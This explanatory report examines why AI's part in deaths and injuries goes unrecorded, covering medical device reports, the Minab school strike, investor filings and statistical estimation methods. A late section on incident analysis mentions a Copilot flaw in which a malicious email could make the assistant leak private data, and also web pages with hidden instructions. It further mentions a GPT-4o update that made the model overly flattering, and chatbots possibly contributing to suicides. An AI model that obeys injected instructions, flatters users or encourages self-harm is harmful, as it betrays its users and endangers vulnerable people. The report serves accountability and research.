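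Under the rules, an event can be reportable even when a user's error played a part. But a doctor who finds a program useless may ignore it, and then neither the doctor nor the manufacturer has an obvious reason to file a report. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI-enabled devices, a lower rate than earlier studies had found for devices without AI. The lower rate may mean that the devices are safer or that their failures are harder to recognise.

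Manufacturers have an interest in how people read reports of malfunctions and injuries. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight such reports in the roughly three years before the device used AI, and at least 100 in the four years or so after. That is about nine times as many per year, but without knowing how many operations used the device, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from greater use. Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, responded that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong.

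Integra's description of the reports is broadly fair. They show that surgeons were using a TruDi system, but not whether its AI played any part in what went wrong. But a company could say the same about almost any MAUDE report, because the FDA doesn't design the reports to establish causes. Of the larger set of 1,401 reports that Reuters linked to devices on the FDA's AI list, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may have concerned problems unrelated to software, such as a broken cable. In others, the software may have contributed, but the writer may not have known or may have left it out.

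At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. It declined to explain each case fully to Reuters. Medtronic may be right, but outsiders can't check without the data from the monitors, so they have to rely on the company's word.

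### Counting the dead after an air strike

Militaries and outside groups use different evidence to count civilian deaths. The US military generally checks a claim against its own strike logs, video and intelligence, and accepts it if it considers the deaths more likely than not. Airwars, a British non-profit, starts with local news, social media posts and lists of names, and grades each claim by how well the sources support it.

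Suppose a bomb hits a house where analysts have seen two fighters, while a family of five is sheltering in the basement. The military's video shows only the roof, so the military may record two dead fighters and no civilians. A local newspaper prints the names of the family, and Airwars records five civilian deaths. The military and Airwars may both be counting honestly, but only the military knows how the house got onto the target list, so Airwars may have no way to find out whether software suggested it.

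On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave a toll of at least 165 civilians, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave one of at least 175 people. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early counts after a disaster often contain mistakes, and the Iranian and American governments both have reasons to prefer a particular number. By every count, the strike was one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians in decades, so it was never likely to go unrecorded, but the part AI played in it is much harder to establish.

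### What is known about AI's part in Minab

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor. Maven, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time people have to review each target is "exceedingly small".

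Published accounts of the Minab strike have changed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Later accounts gave more detail about the error. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources described alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. The alerts prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency".

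By September, the reported explanation for the strike included AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly found three contributing factors: reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

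These accounts can all be true. Officers may have relied too heavily on the software when they approved the target, even if it displayed a correct warning. Whether the deaths are attributable to AI depends on what would have happened without Maven. Planners would probably have struck fewer targets that day and might have had time to look at a recent photograph, but they might also have taken the same outdated entry from an older list. O'Connor compares the strike with a 1988 incident in which the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

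The Pentagon could answer some of these questions, but it had released no findings by November 26. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the officer leading the review submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command then held on to it. In July they demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official gave CNN an innocent explanation for the delay, saying that the failures needed more examination because they went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

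Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told staff the Minab report would stay unpublished at least until after the elections on November 3, though it had been nearly finished for months. If that is right, officials delayed the report for political reasons, but they would have had the same reasons if no AI had been involved.

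It isn't clear whether officials have more reason to blame AI or to leave it out. An official who wants to protect the Maven programme would blame the people who used it, while one who wants to protect a commander would blame the software. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, who could have either motive. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the government told a federal court it had used Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. The admission supported the government's argument in defence of Musk's data centre. Officials were therefore willing to disclose AI's part in the war when it helped their case, which makes secrecy a weaker explanation for their silence about Minab. They could still reasonably treat a general statement about Grok as less sensitive than the details of one strike.

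### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements, so they have some reason to take the filings seriously.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models then sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after. The researchers checked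 whether those filings mentioned the type of risk in question:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after.

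The filings missed 33% of the incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, and 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Differences between companies don't explain this gap, because it also appears within Alphabet, which had warned in advance about the type of risk in 66% of its own system failures and in none of its harms to society. Alphabet presumably knew about the Turkish news sites once the story was public, so ignorance probably doesn't explain what it left out afterwards. Concealment is also a poor explanation, because companies have to disclose only risks that matter to investors, and a Turkish newspaper's lost readers may cost Alphabet almost nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues treat the missing warnings as an absence of disclosure, not as violations of the law. They think a harm tends to enter the filings when someone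 can make the company pay for it, but they had no cost data to test this.

The share of incidents not covered by an earlier company risk warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This fall may overstate the improvement, because a warning that AI may produce harmful content is enough to cover a great many incidents, and almost half of the valid matches between warnings and incidents rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Tesla, which redacts nearly all its federal crash descriptions, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. A general warning can protect a company if shareholders sue, while a detailed account of a crash could help the victim's family.

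The 50% depends on how broadly the study defines a match. It falls to 42% with seven broad types of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. A stricter comparison of the wording would raise it. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Because the incidents come mostly from news coverage, the method can't detect harms that only the company knows about, which would be the easiest to conceal.

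### Gaps without a cover-up

Legal caution can keep a harm out of the public record even when the company is trying hard to prevent another one. The fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes has some basis. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. A company that followed this advice would be keeping incidents from the public out of self-interest, though it wouldn't have to lie. It might fix a dangerous chatbot promptly, and the public would never learn whom the chatbot had hurt.

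In other cases the information doesn't reach the person who needs it. The FDA redacts trade secrets from its reports. It also lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit in early 2025, according to Reuters, so it has fewer people who could spot a pattern. Amodei's ignorance about Minab is plausible because his company supplies a product that runs inside a military system, but a supplier also has reasons not to ask.

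Some companies voluntarily publish unflattering information. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and Medtronic acknowledges on its website that its AI can misclassify real heart problems. These disclosures suggest that companies don't hide everything. They are weaker evidence that companies disclose particular incidents, because a company can publish an overall figure without reporting an individual death.

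### How to tell concealment from ignorance

An investigator can start by finding out who knew about AI's part, and when. If an engineer had linked a patient's injury to the software before the company filed a report blaming the surgeon, ignorance is not a good explanation for the company as a whole, though the person who wrote the report may still not have known about the link. Ford held data from both of its fatal BlueCruise crashes, but no one connected the information. US personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school in Minab, but they may not have known what the software had contributed.

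It also helps to check whether the omissions favour the record-keeper. Imagine 200 injuries involving an AI-enabled device. The device's logs clear the software in 100 of them and implicate it in the other 100. The manufacturer's reports mention the software in 60 cases, which could happen in two ways:

| Why the reports omit the software | Mentions when the logs clear it | Mentions when the logs implicate it |
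|---|---|---|
| Staff are careless or short of time | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Staff leave out what hurts the company | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A reader would need more than the total of 60 to tell these apart. The logs would be enough, but the manufacturer usually holds them, so a regulator or court would have to demand them. None of the studies of MAUDE described here made this comparison.

A change in incentives can provide similar evidence if the information available to the record-keeper stays the same. Suppose a law prevented plaintiffs from using a company's incident reports in court, and the company's reports of AI failures tripled within a month. The company would probably have known about many earlier failures that it hadn't reported. A slow rise over several years would be harder to interpret, because staff might have learned to recognise more failures. The November election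 was a weak test of this kind for the Minab report, which the Pentagon still hadn't released three weeks after the vote. Either the election was not the only reason for the delay, or officials needed more time.

These tests work badly when an organisation has chosen not to know. A carmaker can decide not to collect crash data, and a defence department can cut the staff who investigate civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm. If a military never asks its supplier to log which targets the software proposed, its investigators may later say truthfully that they don't know. Evidence of a deliberate choice would then have to come from contracts, budgets and internal messages,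 such as a supplier's offer to add the log and the military's refusal.

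## How large the gap could be and how to measure it

No source gives a measured undercount of deaths involving AI. On the evidence so far, chatbots may have contributed to anywhere from zero to several hundred suicides a year among their users, and excess mortality data can't narrow that range much.

Researchers in other fields have several ways to estimate how many cases a record has missed. These methods need either a second source of information about the same deaths or a careful check of a sample, and nobody has published either for AI deaths.

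### Two lists of the same deaths

Biologists developed capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Feldman and colleagues did much the same with two lists of police killings. If one list has n1 deaths, another has n2, and m deaths are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

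Suppose one list has 60 deaths involving AI, another has 40, and 24 deaths are on both. The first list has found 24 of the second list's 40 deaths, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all such deaths, its 60 entries imply a total of 100:

60 × 40 / 24 = 100

Together the lists contain 76 different deaths, so 24 are on neither. With lists this short, chance alone could easily move the estimate to 80 or 120.

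Now suppose the people who compile the two lists read the same newspapers. A death that makes the news tends to appear on both lists, and one that doesn't tends to appear on neither. The lists still have 60 and 40 deaths, but 36 are on both:

60 × 40 / 36 ≈ 67

The true total is still 100. The lists now contain 64 different deaths, so the formula gives an estimate of about three missed deaths, when the lists missed 36. The estimate is too high if being on one list makes a death less likely to be on the other. For example, if lawyers told families who sue not to talk to reporters, a list of lawsuits and a list of news stories would overlap too little.

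The method also assumes that every death has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Suppose 50 of the 100 deaths are conspicuous and each list finds 90% of them, while the other 50 are obscure and each list finds 10%. Each list then has 50 deaths. Even if the compilers never read the same sources, about 41 deaths will be on both lists, and the formula will give a total of 61. A researcher who could tell the two kinds of death apart could estimate each separately and reach the correct total of 100.

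Errors in matching the lists also distort the estimate. If misspelt or missing names hide six of the original 24 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* describes a national death database with anonymity rules so strict that the researchers could hardly check their matches.

### Which lists to compare

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the news, which makes them a less suitable pair than they first appear. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources probably overlap substantially. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so both are also likely to miss the same kinds of case.

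The numbers are also very small. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the AIID had six individual cases and the OECD monitor had three. If all three were among the AIID's six, the formula would give a total of six, which would mean the databases had missed no cases. If only one was, the formula would give a total of 18.

It would be better to merge the two databases and compare the result with a list that doesn't rely on journalists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes a similar solution. Two official lists of deaths turned out to be highly interdependent, so the researchers combined them and compared the combined list with church records. For AI, a merged news list could go with several others:

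| Second list | Why it might be independent of the news | What could link them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports that began with data sent by the car | The car sends data whether or not a reporter hears of the crash | A violent crash may destroy the transmitter and also be more likely to make the news, so the estimate would be too high |
| Deaths a chatbot company finds by checking its users against death records | The check covers users nobody has written about | The company may look harder after a news story |
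| Deaths in which a police or coroner's narrative mentions AI | Investigators start from the scene and the family | Reporters get many stories from the police |
| Lawsuits | Some families sue without talking to the press | Reporters read court filings, and lawyers read the news |

Lawsuits are probably the worst source. Police and coroners' narratives are better, but information often passes between official sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, gives the example of a physician who records a death as work-related on the certificate after hearing this from the authorities.

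With only two lists, researchers can't test whether the lists are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. Suppose a third, independent list has 20 deaths. About 19 of them should already be on at least one of the first two lists if the estimate of 67 is right, but only about 13 if the true total is 100.

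A single database can sometimes serve as several lists if its sources are grouped. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used a database of incidents in which migrants died or went missing on the way to Europe. They sorted its sources into four groups: international bodies, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for the groups influencing one another and for the chance of a report depending on how many people died. The database recorded 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents from 2014 to 2025. They estimated the true number of deaths at between 31,922 and 41,413, which means the database included 62% to 81% of deaths. It included a smaller share of incidents, 53% to 72%, because small ones were more likely to go unrecorded.

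A researcher could sort the AIID's sources in the same way, into news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. But an editor who already has a news story may not bother to add the court filing, so a type of source missing from an entry may still have covered the incident. Zens and Sigman's database has the same problem. The method is also of little use for counting deaths that none of the sources would ever record, such as a suicide whose chatbot conversations nobody opened.

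### When some of the entries are false

Capture-recapture assumes that every entry is a real case. If each of the lists of 60 and 40 also had ten false entries that were not on the other, the formula would give 70 × 50 / 24, or about 146. Researchers can reduce this error by checking the entries first, and *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combines such validation with capture-recapture.

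False entries matter even more in a record that covers all deaths. Imagine that certifiers could mark AI's part in a death, and that among 1,000,000 deaths there were 500 true AI cases. With a sensitivity of 20%, the record would catch 100 of them. The number of false entries depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | True cases recorded | False entries | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | about 100 | about 200 |
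| 99.9% | 100 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |

In the first row, the record lists 200 cases instead of 500, and half of the 200 are false. In the second row, it lists more than twice the true number but still misses 400 real cases.

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo the damage. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. The recorded share of deaths is made up of true cases that the record caught and non-cases that it marked by mistake:

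recorded share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first row of the table, the recorded share is 0.00019995 before rounding:

(0.00019995 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.2 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.00009995 / 0.1999 = 0.0005

That is 500 deaths in a million. The second row gives 500 as well.

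The trouble is that the result depends on knowing the specificity almost perfectly. If a researcher sees 200 recorded cases and knows that the sensitivity is 20%, the corrected total varies like this:

| Specificity the researcher assumes | Corrected number of AI deaths |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 |
| 99.995% | 750 |
| 99.99% (the true value) | 500 |
| 99.985% | 250 |
| 99.98% | 0 |

If we assume that less than 99.98% of deaths not involving AI are classified correctly, the estimate is negative, so the assumed error rates can't be right. To tell 99.99% from 99.98%, researchers would have to check tens of thousands of deaths that did not involve AI, because they would expect only one or two mistakes in every 10,000.

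Edwards and colleagues' example shows how much this can matter even for a common condition. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction cut this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from a validation study with only 32 people who did not have HIV.

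The formula can't be used with today's death certificates, because a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100% make its denominator zero. For a record that does have a mark, the error rates must also come from similar deaths. A sensitivity measured on driverless taxi crashes in San Francisco would be of very little use for suicides in rural Alabama.

In their study of pregnancy in Texas crash reports, Rafe and Das avoided the problem of rare cases by applying the correction only to the narratives that their word search had flagged. About 78% of these involved a pregnant person, so a small error in the specificity had little effect on the result. They separately estimated how many cases the search had missed. In their sample of unflagged narratives, the model picked out 45, and human readers confirmed 14 of the 42 they checked. Scaled up to the whole state, this came to about 148 missed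 cases.

Researchers could do the same with coroners' narratives by searching for the names of chatbots and driver-assistance systems. This would find only the deaths in which somebody recorded such a name, so they would need evidence from outside the record to find other deaths involving these systems.

### Linking logs to death records

An AI company's logs can show that its system was in use even if nobody at the scene knew. To count deaths this way, a researcher has to match the users or vehicles in the logs with people who died. The companies hold the logs, the states hold the death certificates, and the federal government runs the National Death Index, which Feldman and colleagues used to study police killings.

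Cars are fairly easy to match because police reports normally include the vehicle identification number. NHTSA could send each carmaker the identification numbers of its cars that were in fatal crashes and ask whether automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Carmakers would need the option to answer "unknown" for cars that had sent no data.

Chatbot users are much harder to match to death records. The National Death Index requires an exact first name, a close match on the last name and a birth year within one year of the correct one. A chatbot account may have only an email address, and a 14-year-old may have claimed to be 19. False matches could also inflate the count. If one in 100,000 living users were matched to someone else's suicide, a search covering 100 million users would add 1,000 false deaths.

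Privacy rules are looser for the dead than for the living. Feldman and colleagues' university exempted their study from ethics review because it involved no living people, but privacy restrictions still kept them from publishing counts for every state and county. The European Union's main data protection law doesn't cover the dead, but member countries can add their own rules. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives the data in a car's event data recorder to the owner or lessee, but allows some uses without consent, including traffic safety research that doesn't identify the owner. The Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose them, though it is less clear how far the law covers conversations with a chatbot.

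To find out which of its users have died, a company has to compare its user list, most of whom are living, with death records. If it sends the list to a government agency, the agency learns who uses the chatbot. If it receives a list of suicides instead, it learns how its users' relatives and neighbours died. An independent body, such as a university, could do the matching and return only totals, but the company and the agency would still have to trust it with their lists.

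Linkage would give a biased result if only the companies with the safest products took part, or if people often deleted their conversations or used a chatbot without an account. It could show that 9,000 or 20,000 chatbot users die by suicide each year, rather than the 14,000 estimated earlier, but somebody would still have to read the conversations to judge whether the chatbot contributed.

### Reviewing a random sample of deaths

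Reading every conversation would take far too long, but experts could thoroughly investigate a random sample of deaths. Because the sample is random, it is independent of any other list by design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in the Atlanta area.

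Hospital reports had 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, of which the hospitals had reported 12 and missed 19. The sample therefore had 188 patients who were not among the 64, and 19 of them, about 10%, had a recurrence. The same share of all 965 patients who were not among the 64 gives about 97.5 missed cases:

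64 + 965 × 19 / 188 ≈ 161.5

The 95% interval was 130 to 204. The hospital reports included about 40% of the recurrences, and finding this out took only 200 reviews.

The share of suicides to which AI contributed is probably much smaller than the share of these patients who had a recurrence. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 1% of the roughly 49,000 American suicides in a year, or 490. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, and chance could put the national estimate anywhere from about 280 to 700. If a chatbot contributed to only 50 suicides, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing none. But if 2,000 thorough reviews found no cases, researchers could still be fairly confident that the national number was below about 75. Doerfler and colleagues note that the sample can also be stratified, so reviewers could include more young people and then give each of them less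 weight in the total.

Reviewers would need the dead person's phone, conversations and medical records, as well as interviews with family and friends. Police, relatives, hospitals and AI companies each hold part of this evidence. American health privacy law lets hospitals share a dead person's records for research under certain conditions. A coroner can often demand evidence, but a research team generally depends on the family's permission and may be unable to unlock the phone.

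Refusals could bias the estimate badly. If 90% of families agreed when a chatbot had contributed and 60% agreed otherwise, a true total of 490 would be estimated at about 730. If the families with the most painful conversations preferred to keep them private, the estimate would be too low.

*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) recommends drawing the sample after the monitoring period ends, so that selection can't affect who appears on the other list. Otherwise, in a study of deaths involving AI, a reviewer might tell a mother about her son's conversations, she might call a newspaper, and his death would then enter an incident database because of the study.

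The same paper extends the method to medical tests with known error rates. But nobody knows the error rate of a person who reads 1,800 pages of conversation and decides whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Comparing the decisions of two reviewers who work separately can show how often they agree, but they may share a mistaken idea of what a harmful conversation looks like.

### Training a model on well-investigated cases

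A model could extend such reviews to deaths that nobody investigated closely, much as researchers did for COVID-19 deaths outside hospital in the study CIDRAP described. It would also be faster than official statistics. National mortality data in the United States can lag by up to two years, according to *Enhancing cause of death prediction*, which tests models that predict cause of death from health records.

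A sample of 2,000 suicides might contain only 20 positive cases, which is very few for a model to learn from. A group of counties could instead agree to examine the phone of everyone who dies by suicide for several years. Their coroners and police would hold the evidence, and the CDC's violent-death file would contain the written summaries.

Those summaries can identify people. Rafe and Das checked 58 crash narratives that described harm to a fetus and found that 25 still had a name, address or other identifier after two rounds of redaction. A research agreement may let named staff read such text, but it may not allow them to send it to an outside company's language model.

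If an investigator never looked at a person's phone, nothing in the file may show whether that person talked to a chatbot every night or never used one. A model trained on publicised cases might flag lonely teenage boys and miss a 60-year-old widow. Its total could look plausible even if most of the individual classifications were wrong.

Even if the files contained useful clues, a model searching them would make many errors. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a model applied to 49,000 suicides, of which 490 were true cases, would flag 392 of the true cases and about 485 other deaths. The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the figure of 490, but only if the error rates were the same in counties where investigators write two lines about a death as in counties where they write two pages.

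A model would be more useful for reading conversations that researchers had already linked to deaths. It could rank thousands of them by how likely they were to show encouragement or dangerous advice. People who hadn't seen the scores could then check a random sample from the top and bottom of the ranking.

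## Design criteria for recording AI's part in a harm

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from a record, but they can't recover a chat history that a company has deleted or crash data that a car never saved. More of this evidence would survive if officials asked about AI soon after a harm. Each of the ten criteria below responds to a failure described earlier. The criteria are a proposal based on the evidence of those failures, and nobody has tested them as a set.

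| Criterion | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask about AI involvement in every case, and keep "unknown" apart from "no" | Death certificates have no field for AI, and many fields in the violent-death file combine "no" with "unknown" |
| 2. Record involvement, contribution and cause separately, with a confidence level | The official probable cause of Elaine Herzberg's death was the safety driver's inattention, although better software would probably have saved her too |
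| 3. Preserve logs and the system version | The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash |
| 4. Base the duty to report on what a company is able to know | Ford held data from two fatal crashes and did not connect it |
| 5. Use several independent reporters | Manufacturers write nearly all the reports on medical devices |
| 6. Allow later revision | Sophie Rottenberg's friend found her ChatGPT conversations five months after her death |
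| 7. Publish exposure | Without mileage, nobody can tell how much of Tesla's large crash total comes from greater use |
| 8. Use shared case identifiers | General Motors and Cruise both reported the same crashes, and the OECD monitor can list one death several times |
| 9. Audit for missed and false entries | Nobody knows how many AI harms any database misses |
| 10. Limit redaction | Tesla redacted the description in 99.9% of its federal crash reports |

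Most of these criteria concern the content of a record. Somebody also has to decide who runs the system and what it is for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven design choices:

- the policy goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
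- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
- whether it takes only actual harms or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report, such as share it, publish it or start an audit

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering their mistakes if they expect a fine. Counting harms is a third goal, which their framework leaves out. A count must include the dull cases as well as the instructive ones. It doesn't require anyone to decide who was at fault, so it can stay separate from punishment, at least in principle.

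### Questions on the form

To be useful, a question about AI should be narrow, naming a type of system and a period. Almost everyone who dies has used some kind of AI, such as the software that ranks search results. A box marked "AI involved" would therefore be true of most deaths, and a certifier in a hurry would probably leave it blank. A police officer could instead record whether any driving automation was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, the window NHTSA already uses. A death investigator could record whether the person had talked to a chatbot about suicide or drugs in the previous month. The choice of a month is arbitrary, so researchers would have to test how much a different period changes the answers.

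"Every case" should also be limited to relevant kinds, such as crashes, suicides, poisonings and deaths during medical care. Asking about chatbots in cases such as an 88-year-old's death at home from heart failure would mostly produce false positives, which could soon outnumber the true cases.

Investigators should enter "no" only if they checked. Suppose 1,000 people die by suicide in one state, and investigators look at the phones of 200 and find conversations with a chatbot about suicide on 30. If the form combines "no" with "unknown", the published figure will be 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If it keeps them apart, readers can see that investigators found such conversations in 15% of the cases they checked. The true share could be anywhere from 3% to 83%, because nobody knows what is on the other 800 phones. It may not be close to 15%, because investigators may have chosen those 200 phones on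 suspicion.

An officer or certifier can usually record only that an AI system was involved. Judging whether the system contributed, and whether the person would otherwise have lived, requires the logs and more time. The form should let the first official mark those questions "not assessed" and leave them to a trained reviewer. The reviewer would also have to state what the system is being compared with, because a "yes" or "no" on cause would otherwise be ambiguous. Rottenberg, for example, might still have died without any chatbot but lived with a better one.

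Each answer needs a confidence level. "Confirmed" could require a log or equally direct evidence, "probable" could require a credible statement that fits the other facts, and "possible" could require only a single unsupported claim. A state with 10 confirmed, 15 probable and 40 possible cases could publish all three numbers, so that readers could use 10 as a strict count or 65 to include every lead.

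### Keeping the logs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe the evidence investigators would need to explain a harm involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an inquiry into a pilot's mistake goes on to look at the working conditions and the airline behind it. They sort causes into three groups:

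- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The label doesn't imply that the software thinks like a person.

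Investigators can often tell these apart only with a full log of the system's inputs and outputs, the documentation for the exact version, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the version and a redacted log, and that the developer keep the complete log in case investigators ask for it. Their example is a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Public notices described the flaw but left out the information outsiders would need to determine why the assistant had followed the email's instructions or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

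Records should include the chatbot's version because a chatbot can change overnight. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. If a person died that week, a record that said only "ChatGPT" would not show whether they had been talking to the old version or the new one. Researchers also need the version to check whether deaths changed after a safety update.

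Deciding how long a company should keep its logs is harder. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. Under a 30-day limit, a family that started asking questions five months after a death would be too late to get the logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs for longer where harm is more likely or more serious.

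Among chatbot logs, conversations about suicide are the obvious candidates for longer storage. But going by OpenAI's own estimate of how common these conversations are, the company would be storing the most private thoughts of more than a million people a week, very few of whom will die by suicide. Restricting access to investigators with legal authority would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it. The choice is easier for cars, because 20 seconds of data on whether automation was on reveals very little about anyone's private life.

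### Who should report

Consumer Reports proposes basing the duty to report on what a company is technically able to know, which would stop carmakers from gaining by collecting less data. But "able to know" needs a concrete definition. For cars, it could mean that the carmaker must check whether automation had been on whenever a car makes an automatic emergency call. That check might have let Ford find the Philadelphia crash within a day instead of a month. A chatbot company usually can't tell when a user dies, but the rule could require it to search complaints, lawsuits and news reports for its product's name.

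Wei and Heim give two examples of how companies respond to vague or incomplete rules. NHTSA once failed to make clear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied defects and answered questions in misleading language, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. After states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

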